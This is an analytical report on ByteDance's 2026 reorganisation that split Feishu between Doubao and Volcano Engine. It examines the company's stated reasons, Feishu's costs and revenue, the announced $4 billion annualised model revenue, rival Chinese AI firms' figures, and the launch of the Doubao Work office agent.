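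Feishu also brings customers to the combined sales force. It added the coffee chains Luckin and Starbucks in 2026, and its number of small and medium-sized customers grew 70% in a year, according to 吴. Feishu's staff already know who makes decisions at these companies. They have also sold AI, since most new customers were buying it along with the office software. Volcano Engine's staff can contribute skills that Feishu's may lack, such as estimating a token bill or choosing a cheaper model.

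But a single sales force can neglect part of what it sells. In the worked example, persuading a customer to start using agents would bring in 1.38 million yuan a year, compared with about 100,000 from selling it another 100 office accounts. If Tan judges salespeople by revenue, they have good reason to concentrate on agents and offer Feishu cheaply to win the deal. That could benefit ByteDance as a whole but leave little money or attention for customers who mainly want reliable chat and documents.

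Separating sellers from developers is also a problem because the two may want different things. According to insiders cited by 华尔街见闻, Doubao Work ran only on ByteDance's own models in September, but would later let companies connect models they had bought elsewhere and pay the other supplier directly. That would make the product Zhao's team develops attractive to more companies, but Tan's team would sell fewer tokens to customers who used other models. ByteDance was also developing smaller models to reduce customers' costs, which could also reduce what customers spend unless they used the models much more.

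The merger also left two people with much the same job in marketing. On October 26, SeeMotion reported that Shi Zhijun would step down and become an adviser, a role people at ByteDance often take before leaving. Shi was Feishu's chief strategy officer but worked mostly on branding, growth and public relations. Volcano Engine already had a marketing head, Yan Hailun, who had joined in 2020 and worked with Tan for years. One Feishu employee said Shi was leaving because there was no position left. ByteDance did not respond to SeeMotion's questions, so the report remains unconfirmed.

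Shi's team had given Feishu its slogan, "Advanced teams use Feishu first" (先进团队，先用飞书), and promoted the product as a way to adopt ByteDance's management methods. Selling Feishu this way is different from offering a low price per million tokens, and doing it well takes people who believe in the product. According to SeeMotion, Shi's staff faced being transferred, looking for other jobs inside the company, or leaving. A former Feishu employee doubted that anyone would still pay to advertise Feishu now that it had become an accessory to Doubao and Volcano Engine.

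## What ByteDance said it wanted, and how outsiders explained the move

ByteDance said it broke up Feishu so that its office software, AI assistant and cloud business would work together more closely. In its reported statements, it did not mention saving money or Feishu's losses. Commentators explained the move differently, saying that Feishu cost more than it earned, that AI agents were making office software less valuable, and that Doubao needed customers who would pay for its computing.

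### ByteDance's stated aims, from June to September

Five weeks before the break-up, chief executive Liang Rubo said in a video speech to Volcano Engine's conference on June 23 that "climbing the AI peak" was the most important thing for ByteDance and that it required focus. For several years the company had been narrowing its range of businesses to concentrate on AI and, within AI, on better models. *飞书告别独立时代，WorkBuddy领跑、千问入局，AI办公打响“桌面战争* (李, 2026), which reports the speech, treats the break-up of Feishu as the next step in that narrowing.

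Liang also said that model access was becoming a basic business for ByteDance. According to 唐辰同学 (2026), in *豆包被迫收费养家，反而拉高了「DAA」的能见度*, the company had until then regarded it as experimental, and Liang promised it firm, long-term investment. 唐辰同学 also concludes that ByteDance's AI now had to make money, but this is an inference, since Liang was promising to spend.

ByteDance said on July 30 that it wanted Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine to coordinate more closely in "enterprise productivity", meaning products and services for work inside companies, Caixin reported. It also said that the new sales organization, the Creativity Service Platform, would bring together the company's capabilities for serving business customers to better meet their AI needs.

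ByteDance was probably the source of a further aim, giving higher priority to selling AI to companies. 吕 stated this aim as fact, without crediting anyone, on the morning of the announcement. *字节跳动调整AI业务组织 整合飞书、豆包与火山引擎To B能力* (李, 2026), published the same morning, also described a strategic upgrade of AI sales to businesses, with the same figures and the same quotation from Liang's June speech. Three days later, however, 丁 credited the aim to unnamed observers.

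Liang gave a fuller explanation on September 15, at Feishu's annual conference. He said that agents had become usable at the end of 2025 and that AI had since spread faster at work. 董 reports him saying that an agent depends heavily on its model and also has to work with people, other agents and the workplace they share. Liang argued that companies therefore had to integrate agents, models and collaborative workplaces closely, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*.

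Liang gave each business a role. Doubao Work would supply the agent, Feishu the company's information and tools, and Volcano Engine what companies needed to build their own agents. 钛媒体 adds that he thought AI required a systematic change in how people work, beyond any one set of tools. He promised to put more resources into the enterprise market, but these reports give no amount.

The September explanation is more specific than the July one, and it fits the timing. If agents became usable only at the end of 2025, ByteDance had little reason to combine the businesses much earlier. But it explains the cooperation better than the new reporting lines. ByteDance had already linked Doubao and Feishu accounts while Xie Xin, Feishu's head, still reported to Liang. It could have ordered more joint products without putting Feishu's developers under Doubao.

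Zhang Yi, chief analyst at the research firm iiMedia, said that businesses that run independently for a long time duplicate each other's development and sales work, and their AI ends up cut off from the office tasks it should help with. He said a merged organization can offer customers a more complete product. But he also saw a risk that ByteDance might give ordinary office collaboration a lower priority, and that it might experiment less, because independent units are better at trying things out.

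### Where the outside figures come from

Outsiders' explanations rely on a handful of figures, which later articles often repeat without saying where they came from.

| Figure | Origin | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Feishu's annualized revenue for 2025: over 3 billion yuan | Caijing, cited by 丁 | Press report; Feishu has not confirmed it |
| Growth in that revenue, second quarter of 2026: over 100% | Caijing, cited by 丁 | Press report; Feishu has not confirmed it |
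| Feishu's staff costs: 3.2 to 4 billion yuan a year | Relayed by China Entrepreneur | Estimate |
| New Feishu customers in that quarter that also bought its AI products: over 90% | ByteDance's July 30 announcement | Probably a company statement |
| Doubao app's income: under 1 million yuan a day | LatePost, June 16 | Press report; no source named |
| Doubao app's computing: tens of millions of yuan a day | LatePost, June 16 | LatePost's own estimate |

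Caijing's growth figure was public before the break-up. 36Kr's *企业开始为AI重选平台，是时候重新理解飞书了* (2026) cited it on July 22 and presented Feishu as a growing business.

Some articles also changed the figures they repeated. 李 calls the 3 billion yuan Feishu's revenue for 2025, but Caijing reported it as annualized revenue. The two can differ a lot for a growing business. If a company signs its largest contract in December, its annualized revenue can include a full year of that contract, although the company has earned only a month's worth.

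### Feishu's costs

Feishu reportedly had about 4,000 employees, which fits the 5,000 it had before cutting about 1,000 jobs in 2024. The estimate of 3.2 to 4 billion yuan a year works out to 800,000 to 1 million yuan per employee. Because these figures are so round, whoever made the estimate probably multiplied the headcount by an assumed cost per person, without seeing Feishu's accounts.

If annualized revenue was 3 billion yuan, it was 200 million to 1 billion yuan less than Feishu's staff costs alone. Computing and marketing costs would widen the gap. Revenue for 2025 was also probably lower than the annualized figure, because Feishu was growing.

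However, this calculation compares the payroll with 2025 revenue, and ByteDance made its decision in mid-2026. Caijing put Feishu's 2025 growth at about 60%, so its annualized revenue in mid-2025 was probably 2.2 to 2.4 billion yuan. Growth of 100% over the following year would bring that to 4.4 to 4.8 billion, enough to cover even the higher payroll estimate if Feishu had not hired many more people.

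The sum also leaves out the value of the software Feishu provides to ByteDance's own employees, but including it would change little. At Lark's price of $12 a month, accounts for 100,000 employees would cost about 100 million yuan a year.

Feishu's losses are therefore a weak explanation for the timing. By the same calculation, its annualized revenue was only about 1.9 billion yuan at the end of 2024, so the gap between revenue and costs must have been much larger then. ByteDance cut jobs that year but left the unit independent, and broke it up in 2026, when revenue was catching up with costs.

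The amounts are also small for ByteDance. According to 摩根商研所's *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026), the South China Morning Post reported that the company planned to raise its 2026 spending on AI infrastructure to more than 200 billion yuan, and ByteDance did not comment on the figure. Even a gap of 1 billion yuan at Feishu would equal only half a percent of that. Cost may still have helped persuade ByteDance to merge the two sales teams, which were calling on some of the same companies. 字母榜 argued on the day of the announcement that this overlap had wasted resources and given customers a poor experience.

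### Whether agents weaken office software as a separate business

Several commentators think Feishu lost its independence because AI agents changed what companies want to buy. Huxiu's *字节越来越善变了* (2026) makes the argument most fully. Companies used to pay for chat, documents and meetings to help employees coordinate, but now they want software that does some of the work. In Huxiu's opinion, customers are becoming less willing to pay for the chat and documents themselves, so years of work on Feishu's features are losing value.

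Feishu also depended on the Doubao models for its AI functions. Huxiu concludes that Feishu's decline was certain once ByteDance decided to build a single AI product for work. An industry insider made a similar argument to China Entrepreneur, saying that Feishu brought in several billion yuan a year but could not become an "entrance", the Chinese technology industry's term for the program people open first and use to reach everything else. The insider said Feishu would therefore achieve more by merging with Doubao and Volcano Engine.

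钛媒体's *字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化* (2026) lists five layers that an agent needs, which are a model, computing power, data, tools and an entry point. Volcano Engine was strong in the first two and Feishu in the others. An AI executive quoted in the article called such mergers inevitable but said this one would depend on how well Doubao developed.

American companies were making similar changes. 字母榜 notes that Google brought its research assistant NotebookLM into Gemini in April 2026, and that Anthropic combined chat, general agent work and coding in Claude's desktop program in May. These cases support the idea that AI companies want one main product. They are less useful as evidence about Feishu, because NotebookLM and Claude's coding tool were AI products from the start and did not hold years of a customer's contracts and access rights.

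Feishu's growth is the main evidence against Huxiu's argument. Its annualized revenue reportedly more than doubled in a year, while customers were supposedly losing interest in paying for office software. Huxiu gives no prices or sales figures for this claim. It cites the popularity of Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy, but visits to WorkBuddy show only that people use agents, not that their employers have stopped paying for document and chat software.

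In September, Feishu said that its annualized revenue had grown 2.5 times as fast in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, its fastest growth since it was founded. 吴 makes clear that the 2.5 times refers to the growth rate, not to revenue itself. If the latest rate was 100%, the earlier one was 40%. That agrees well with Caijing's figures, although Feishu did not disclose its revenue or either growth rate.

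The other figure, that more than 90% of new customers also bought AI products, could support either side. It suggests that companies want office software and AI together, as Liang argued, but it might also mean that they now come for the AI and accept the chat and documents as part of the package. The figure counts a company that adds one cheap AI function the same as one that spends most of its budget on agents, and it leaves out existing customers, who may be less interested. To settle the question, Feishu would have to publish its AI revenue separately from its revenue from ordinary accounts.

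Part of the growth may also have come from customers who signed up in early 2026 to try the open-source agent OpenClaw. They might switch to another agent just as quickly.

China Entrepreneur argues that Feishu also could not have become an entrance by itself because its customers came from too narrow a group and it had made little headway in traditional industries. But in September Feishu said that nine of the ten most valuable listed Chinese carmakers used it "wholly or partly", a definition that a carmaker could meet with a single department. Feishu's customers by then also included the soy sauce maker Haitian and the car-parts supplier Bosch, so the magazine's description was at least becoming out of date.

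AI agents explain the merger of the product teams better than Feishu's losses do, because agents gave Doubao's developers a practical reason to want Feishu's documents and access rights. Feishu's growth suggests that office software was still a good business when ByteDance ended Feishu's independence. ByteDance may have thought the software would be worth more inside Doubao.

### Doubao's computing costs

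The third explanation concerns Doubao's finances more than Feishu's. *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* (高 and 陈, 2026) is the original LatePost report on Doubao's finances. Users placed orders worth only about 10 million yuan a day through the app, so ByteDance earned little commission.

LatePost estimated the app's computing costs from Volcano Engine's public prices, the profit margin on the Doubao models and how people use the app. Fifteen to 20 minutes of typed conversation cost only a few hundredths of a yuan. Reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video calls cost several times as much, and sometimes dozens of times as much. The estimate excludes the cost of the data centers ByteDance built to train the models.

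"Tens of millions" is a wide range. If the figure were 30 million yuan a day, each of the app's 200 million daily users would cost 0.15 yuan a day. The app would spend about 11 billion yuan a year on computing and earn less than 400 million.

Some articles cite a much higher figure from the brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities, which in May estimated a cost of 132 to 240 million yuan a day, or 48 to 88 billion a year. 野生编辑部 describes it as ByteDance's total daily cost, including Doubao's free service, while 唐辰同学 describes it as the cost of the free service alone, using the cheapest Doubao model. The range matches the cost of 120 trillion tokens, the daily total in April, at 1.1 to 2 yuan per million. If the brokerage calculated it that way, it also counted tokens that outside customers had paid for. LatePost's lower estimate is the better guide to the app's cost.

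唐辰同学 also says that Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine, announced the app's costs and income at the June conference. This is probably a mix-up, since 摩根商研所 reports that Tan gave the number of tokens there but attributes the income figure to LatePost. ByteDance does not appear to have confirmed the income or the cost.

LatePost added that Seedance's revenue of more than 1 billion yuan a month roughly offset the computing costs of the Doubao app. Tan denied such figures, but even if they were correct, the comparison overstated Seedance's contribution because it ignored the cost of running Seedance itself. At the 70% gross margin LatePost reported, each 1 billion yuan of monthly revenue would leave about 700 million yuan, or about 23 million a day.

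ByteDance could not rely on subscriptions to cover the rest. According to *豆包收费背后* (路, 2026), Morgan Stanley estimated that they might bring in between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year. To reach the higher amount, Doubao would need 525 million monthly users, up from 382 million in June, and 3% of them would have to pay. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the higher amount would be about 10.5 billion yuan, nearly enough to cover costs of 30 million yuan a day. The lower amount would cover about 6% of those costs. Subscribers also use more computing than other users, since they pay for the most demanding tasks.

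ByteDance may not have expected much from subscriptions. *字节开始跟你算账了* (黄, 2026) reported that the share of users who paid would not be one of the company's core targets for 2026. Charging the public was mainly a way to improve Doubao's agents, which ByteDance could then sell to companies. Volcano Engine had about 200 customers that each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year, twice as many as six months earlier.

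The best evidence for this explanation is an insider report that LatePost published in June, six weeks before the break-up. LatePost wrote that a senior ByteDance executive had visited the American AI company Anthropic about two months earlier. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses that use its coding tool. Soon after the visit, ByteDance began moving AI resources from products for the general public to products for companies. Its top managers also told Volcano Engine to increase revenue from model access tenfold. ByteDance's July statements fit this account well, and LatePost could not have tailored it to the reorganization, which had not yet happened.

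But Feishu's existing revenue of 3 billion yuan a year, or about 8 million a day, could not solve Doubao's problem. It was far less than the app's estimated computing costs, and Feishu spent all of it on its own business. Feishu could instead offer customers that were used to paying for software and whose employees might start using agents every day. ByteDance knew that companies would pay because its model business had, by its own count, already reached $4 billion in annualized revenue.

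Doubao's need for paying customers explains why Feishu's salespeople went to Volcano Engine, but it is a weaker explanation for why Feishu's developers went to Doubao, because the app's free users cost ByteDance as much to serve after the merger as before.

### Whether ByteDance demoted Feishu

Commentators called the change a demotion from the first day. 开柒 wrote on July 30 that Feishu had lost rank and been split up, with Doubao and Volcano Engine each "eating" a piece. 开柒 guessed that Feishu's managers were unhappy and argued that ByteDance had given up on making each of the three a big business of its own. 开柒 also considered the change normal, because ByteDance reorganizes every year or two and moves resources to whatever matters most at the time. All of this is opinion, although the new reporting lines clearly show the loss of rank.

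Other signs seemed at first to point the same way. 李 noted that Feishu had presented its new products in low-key online broadcasts in March and July, and that by the end of July it had not announced its usual annual conference. But Feishu held the conference on September 15, and Liang attended it for the first time.

董 describes Liang's speech there as a clear reply to doubts about Feishu's standing. Liang went over Feishu's history, including the long preparation for its release. 李 (2026), in *梁汝波现身！飞书8.0正式发布，上半年ARR增长为去年同期2.5倍*, quotes him as saying that "we have always believed" office collaboration systems are crucial. The Chinese could mean crucial to ByteDance or to companies in general. Observers also took Liang's presence, and the event title's listing of Feishu before Doubao Work, as support for Feishu.

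Liang's strongest argument was that Microsoft's office software had done well through each change in technology, from Office to Office 365 and then Teams, and had kept an even more secure market position than its operating system. If he is right, agents will not necessarily make Feishu obsolete, contrary to what Huxiu expects. Microsoft has always sold Office alongside its other products, though, so the example gives ByteDance a reason to keep its office software but not to keep it independent.

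Liang's critics were talking about Feishu's place in the company, and he only partly addressed that by stressing how much office software mattered. None of the reports mention Liang restoring Xie's direct line to him or giving Feishu back its own sales staff. So Feishu lost rank, even if ByteDance values the product as highly as Liang said.

Spending would be a better test of his reply than the order of names in a conference title. 财新网's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026) pairs Feishu's record growth with ByteDance's larger investment in the enterprise market in its headline, but Liang promised the money to the enterprise market as a whole. ByteDance could keep that promise by buying more computing power for Volcano Engine or hiring more developers for Doubao Work, without spending more on Feishu's chat and documents.

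## The $4 billion revenue figure released with the announcement

With the July 30 announcement, ByteDance gave its first revenue figure for its large-model business, which sells access to AI models such as Doubao. 财新网 reported that the company put the business's annualized revenue (ARR) at $4 billion, based on average consumption in July, and said this was more than all other Chinese model companies combined.

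ByteDance arrived at the $4 billion figure by scaling up its July revenue from AI models to a full year. It had not earned that much from the models over any twelve months, although Stanciuc wrote that the company "now makes about $4bn a year from AI".

### From one month to a year

An annualized figure of $4 billion corresponds to about $333 million a month. If customers had used 10% more in August at the same prices, ByteDance's revenue that month would have been about $33 million higher, but the annualized figure would have risen by $400 million. A 10% fall in usage that month would have lowered it to $3.6 billion.

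Changes of that size are normal in this business. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) reported in March that use of the models on Volcano Engine had grown by more than 60% in under two months. Annualized revenue also depends on the period used to calculate it. Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026) gives two annualized figures for the model developer Zhipu in August, $1.6 billion based on the whole month and $2 billion based on the latest week.

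"Consumption" probably means what customers used during the month. Cloud customers often pay in advance, so a count of payments could be high in July just because a few customers had topped up their accounts. Counting use avoids that problem, but the total may include use that nobody paid full price for, such as customers spending free credits or ByteDance's own apps using the models.

Growth since 2025 is very large however the figure is read. Volcano Engine earned about 1.5 billion yuan from model access in all of 2025, according to figures from the technology outlet 36Kr cited by 野生编辑部. The commentary converts $4 billion to 27.2 billion yuan, or nearly 2.3 billion yuan a month. At that rate, revenue in July alone would have exceeded the total for 2025.

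36Kr also reported that Volcano Engine had raised its 2026 target for model access from 10 billion to 15 billion yuan, ten times the 2025 total. Six months at July's rate would bring in 13.6 billion yuan, so the unit would have needed only 1.4 billion from the first half to reach its target, which looks too easy. KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models not lower prices will decide the MaaS* reported in June that the unit had already raised its annual goal, so the target may have been out of date by July. Or the $4 billion may include income that does not count toward the target.

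### What ByteDance may have counted

ByteDance did not say which products make up its "large-model business". Model access sold by Volcano Engine is surely the largest part. Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, which summarizes a report by the research group Epoch AI, says the ByteDance figure mainly reflects model access. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* says it also covers cloud computing and related businesses, but doesn't explain the basis for this. Epoch's reading fits ByteDance's wording better.

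It is less clear how much of the $4 billion came from subscriptions to the Doubao app. ByteDance began charging on June 24, so July was the first full month of subscriptions. 野生编辑部 infers that about nine-tenths of the $4 billion came from businesses, though ByteDance published no such split. For subscriptions to supply the other tenth, about 227 million yuan in July, some 3.3 million people would have had to subscribe to the cheapest tier, at 68 yuan a month. That is under 1% of the app's monthly users, so it is possible, but it would have been a very fast start.

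Feishu's AI products could not have added much to the total. Feishu's annualized revenue for 2025 was about 3 billion yuan, or 11% of the total, and AI products were only part of that. The office agent Doubao Work launched on August 25, too late to contribute anything.

The video generator Seedance probably contributed a great deal of this revenue. Tan Dai told 36Kr that Seedance supplied more than half of the unit's model-access revenue in 2026 (Zhang and Deng, 2026, *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了*). If the whole $4 billion were model access and Seedance's share held in July, Seedance would have brought in more than 1.1 billion yuan that month. Yet in June Tan had dismissed rumors of more than 1 billion yuan a month as too high. Seedance may have grown quickly after the denial, or its share of revenue may have fallen. The $4 billion may also include other income, which would make Seedance's part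 smaller.

ByteDance's own use of its models would be the most important thing to exclude from the figure. When Douyin runs a Doubao model, Volcano Engine can record a charge, but the money only moves from one part of ByteDance to another. Companies normally leave such charges out of group revenue. An annualized figure in a staff announcement does not have to follow accounting rules, and ByteDance did not say whether it had excluded these charges.

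### What might remain after computing costs

ByteDance gave no profit figure either, and other companies' gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service) vary too much to estimate its profit from them. Zhang gives 24.6% for Zhipu's model access in the first half of 2026 and an estimated 70% to 80% for DeepSeek's V4 models. At Zhipu's margin, $4 billion in revenue would leave about $1 billion a year, and at DeepSeek's, about $3 billion.

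Several people in the industry told 36Kr they thought Seedance's margin was 90%, well above LatePost's figure of 70%, but Tan said the actual margin was lower. Even so, Seedance faces less competition than text models and sells at higher prices, so ByteDance's average margin is probably higher than Zhipu's.

Profit also depends on the mix of customers. According to Zhang, the developer MiniMax had a gross margin of 69.4% on its services for businesses and developers in the first nine months of 2025, but only 4.7% on its consumer apps. Whether ByteDance included Doubao subscriptions could therefore affect profit more than it affects the $4 billion revenue figure.

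Gross margin also leaves out the researchers' pay and the computing used to train new models. ByteDance can afford these costs because of its other businesses. The group's net profit was $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Profit fell by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier, although revenue rose about 30%. The decline indicates heavy spending on AI, but it doesn't show whether the model business covered its own costs.

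### Why six cents per million tokens is not a price

李 gives the $4 billion alongside another large number, the more than 180 trillion tokens a day that the Doubao models were processing by June. It is tempting to divide one by the other:

- $4 billion ÷ 365 days = about $11 million a day
- 180 trillion tokens = 180 million lots of one million tokens
- $11 million ÷ 180 million = about $0.06 per million tokens

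Six US cents is about 0.41 yuan. Even cached input, the cheapest kind on Volcano Engine's price list for Doubao 2.1 Pro, cost 1.2 yuan, about three times as much.

One problem is that the revenue is for July but the tokens are for June, and use was growing fast. KrASIA reports 50% growth since the end of 2025, but CnTechPost reports that the total passed 100 trillion only in March. The 50% more likely measures the rise from 120 trillion at the start of April, or roughly 15% a month. If that rate continued, the July total would have been about 207 trillion, and the result would drop to 5.3 cents.

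A much larger distortion comes from tokens that nobody paid for, since the 180 trillion includes ByteDance's internal use and the Doubao app's mostly free traffic. ByteDance has not published outside customers' share of the tokens. If they accounted for half the tokens and all the revenue, they would have paid an average of 12 cents per million. If they accounted for a tenth of the tokens, the average would be 61 cents, or about 4 yuan, much closer to the 6 yuan price of new input on Doubao 2.1 Pro.

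National statistics suggest that unpaid use is substantial. CGTN (2026) cites a National Data Bureau figure showing that China used an average of 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, and it puts Doubao above 120 trillion a day that month. Doubao would then account for about 86% of the country's use, far more than Volcano Engine's 49.5% share of the public-cloud market in IDC's ranking. Internal and free use, which IDC's ranking excludes, could explain some of the gap, though the bureau and ByteDance may also count tokens differently.

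野生编辑部 worked in the other direction, valuing all 180 trillion tokens at what it considered the lowest outside prices, 0.5 to 1 yuan per million tokens. The total came to 33 to 66 billion yuan a year. Since this is more than the 27.2 billion yuan ByteDance announced, the company evidently did not count every token at those prices. It could still have included some internal use at a discount.

Seedance also makes the average harder to interpret. If it brings in half the revenue but uses a small share of the tokens, the average for text is closer to 3 cents than 6. The six-cent figure is useful mainly for showing that ByteDance processes far more tokens than it sells.

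### Whether ByteDance was ahead of all its Chinese rivals combined

Caixin Global noted that ByteDance did not identify the companies in its comparison. The obvious candidates are the independent developers Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi assistant) and DeepSeek. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models and sells access to them through its cloud business.

The earlier figures below come from 野生编辑部, except MiniMax's, which comes from Huxiu. Most of the later figures come from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), as summarized in ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The higher figures for Zhipu and DeepSeek come from Zhang.

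| Company | Latest annualized revenue before August | August or September |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $1 billion (July) | $1.6–1.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.4–0.5 billion (July) | $0.5–1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.3–0.43 billion (April–May) | $0.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $0.3 billion (June) | $1 billion |
| **Four independent developers** | **$2.0–2.2 billion** | **$3.9–4.6 billion** |
| Alibaba | $1.2 billion (May) | $2.4 billion |
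| **All five** | **$3.2–3.4 billion** | **$6.3–7.0 billion** |

ByteDance's claim was almost certainly true of the independent developers in July. MiniMax and Moonshot had grown since their last figures, but even if both had already reached their August levels, the four developers together would have had at most $3.3 billion. Rhodium also counted the short-video company Kuaishou. Subtracting the other six companies from Rhodium's total of $10.7 billion leaves about $0.4 billion for Kuaishou, and adding that to the four developers' total would still have left ByteDance ahead.

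With Alibaba included, the claim is doubtful. 野生编辑部 found that ByteDance's revenue was larger than that of Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot combined, but it left out MiniMax and used a two-month-old figure for Alibaba. With the oldest figures for each company, ByteDance exceeds the combined total of all five by at least $600 million, but with $2.4 billion for Alibaba, it falls short.

Alibaba should count because its cloud unit sells model access much as Volcano Engine does, and it would be inconsistent to include ByteDance's cloud sales but not Alibaba's. It is less clear how much of Alibaba's revenue to include. According to The Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*, Alibaba's model platform also sells access to models from its rivals Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, and the income covers computing as well as the models.

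Alibaba's reported totals vary accordingly. The $1.2 billion figure is 8 billion yuan, which 野生编辑部 describes as all of Alibaba Cloud's AI-related income, including computing and industry-specific projects. But an unofficial tracker, China AI Map's *Revenue & ARR*, lists about $4.9 billion for Alibaba's wider AI business in June, with a note that the companies' figures are not directly comparable. If the tracker is right, Alibaba alone was ahead of ByteDance on a broad definition, and the 8 billion yuan must cover less than 野生编辑部 says.

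IDC's ranking is another reason for doubt, because a company with 49.5% of a market is slightly smaller than all its competitors combined. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because its period and unit of measurement are unclear. IDC's market could also include cloud companies that mainly sell other developers' models, and ByteDance may not have counted those companies as "model companies".

Huxiu's industry totals are even less favorable to ByteDance, rising from about $4 billion in December 2025 to $10 billion in June and nearly $13 billion in August. If the July total was at least $10 billion, ByteDance's share was at most 40%. Huxiu's August total is about $2.3 billion higher than Rhodium's, possibly because it used a broader figure for Alibaba.

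### Figures published after July

Rhodium and Epoch still used ByteDance's July figure of $4 billion in September, and so did EconoTimes on November 10. They compared it with more recent figures for the other companies, which may make ByteDance's lead look smaller than it was. Zhipu's annualized revenue grew by about 60% between July and August, and nobody outside ByteDance knows whether ByteDance's grew as fast.

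The same reports compare ByteDance with American companies. OpenAI had about $40 billion in annualized revenue and Anthropic about $65 billion, roughly ten and sixteen times as much as ByteDance, and these differences are too large for a month or two to matter.

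## Doubao Work, and the team moves that followed in August and September

On August 24, 2026, twenty-five days after splitting up Feishu, ByteDance moved two more teams to Doubao, those behind the coding tool TRAE and the agent-building tool Coze. The next day it launched the office agent Doubao Work.

### The transfer of the TRAE and Coze teams

36Kr first reported the transfer in 张's *字节AI 生产力整合* (2026). Both teams moved in full, and their product and operations staff began reporting to Zhao Qi, who had taken over Feishu's developers in July. They had belonged to ByteDance's department for product development and engineering architecture. The number of people who moved is not public.

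By then ByteDance was building agents for office work in several products. TRAE, which began as a tool for programmers, had added TRAE Work for general office tasks. Coze let customers build their own agents. Feishu had its AI product aily, and since June the Doubao app had offered an "office task" mode. A company that wanted an agent to prepare its weekly sales report could plausibly have tried any of the four.

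*赛马之后，字节收兵* (石, 2026) explains the transfer as the end of an internal race. ByteDance lets several teams try their own approach while a market is still unclear, then stops the duplicate work once it has chosen a direction. The overlap between the four products fits that explanation, but it fits a simpler one equally well, that as agents improved, TRAE and Coze drifted toward the same customers without anyone having planned a race.

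At the all-staff meeting on August 6, chief executive Liang Rubo said he favored Doubao because he hoped it would become a "trunk" business like Douyin, one large enough to pull related businesses along.

ByteDance planned to continue TRAE's IDE (the program in which programmers write and test code) and the version run by typed commands as a line of coding products under the Doubao brand. It also repeated its July promise to preserve existing users' rights.

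### The disputed cuts to a Doubao chat team

In September ByteDance reassigned people who worked on Doubao's chat functions, and the company and the press disagree about how many. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) relays a LatePost report that ByteDance was cutting the general Session team of roughly 50 people by about half. The team worked on strategy for the chat product and evaluated it. Some members would move to the Feishu team or Doubao's monetization team, and others might lose their jobs. ByteDance was also shrinking a second team, Product Posttrain-Chat, because there was less dialogue work.

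Liu Xing, the head of public relations, called the reports of mass layoffs inaccurate on September 24. Liu said the team had fewer than 50 people, the change affected 11 of them and three were leaving the company, according to TechNode's *Doubao says reports of mass layoffs in its general-session team are inaccurate* (2026).

Half of the 50-person team would be 25 people, while 11 is just over a fifth. The two accounts do agree that the team shrank and that some of its work moved elsewhere in Doubao. Liu said it went to the transaction and work teams.

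Liu's denial is more credible because it gives exact numbers, which people on the team could contradict, than if it had only called the report "inaccurate". But LatePost described a reduction that was still under way, so both accounts could be right if more people left after September 24. In the reported reply, Liu also didn't mention the second team. Even on LatePost's figures, the Session cuts are too small to suggest that ByteDance was giving up on chat, and TechNode notes that the company was still working to improve the chat experience.

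### What Doubao Work does, and which products it replaced

Doubao Work takes a goal from the user and works until it has a result to deliver. According to Jiemian's *飞书与豆包工作首次协同亮相，字节加码AI办公* (2026), it can create Word files, spreadsheets, slides, web pages and applications, edit part of one without redoing the rest, and continue long tasks on remote servers.

Doubao Work can also operate a browser or a virtual desktop with the user's permission, according to eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A virtual desktop runs on a server and appears in a window on the user's screen, so a mistake there won't necessarily damage files on the user's own computer.

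Much of this was already possible in June. Jiemian's *ByteDance launches paid Doubao Pro plans with AI agent capabilities* describes a paid version of the Doubao app that could use a computer and a browser and run tasks on a schedule. In one demonstration described in 龙's *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*, Doubao sorted the material in a folder, found the text for a given date and scheduled it as a post on the social network Weibo. The main addition in August was the link to a company's records in Feishu, which some customers had been testing in the enterprise edition since the summer.

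ByteDance meant Doubao Work to be its single brand for office AI, but it did not simply shut the older products down.

| Earlier product | What ByteDance did with it |
|---|---|
| TRAE Work | Planned to combine its functions with Doubao's; still offered it in October |
| Coze | Planned to combine its functions with Doubao's |
| TRAE's coding tools | Kept them, under the Doubao brand |
| Feishu's aily partner | Renamed it Doubao Work Partner |
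| The Doubao app's office task mode | Probably developed it into Doubao Work |

TRAE Work is the clearest exception to the single brand. On October 10, TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026) reported that ByteDance had combined it with the coding tool TraeCode. The company therefore still had two agents for office work more than six weeks after the launch. It may have kept the TRAE version because programmers also plan projects and write documents, and prefer to do so in the program where they code.

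### What it costs

ByteDance announced no price at launch. People who downloaded the desktop program or updated the app received 30 days of subscription access, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Doubao Work with Feishu integration and 30-day free access* (2026).

The paid Doubao app's prices, from June, are the nearest guide to what an individual might pay. The last column shows each price divided by the allowance.

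| Plan | Yuan per month | Allowance for office tasks and similar work | Yuan per standard allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68 | More than five times the free version's | 68 |
| Enhanced | 200 | Four times the standard plan's | 50 |
| Premium | 500 | Ten times the standard plan's | 50 |

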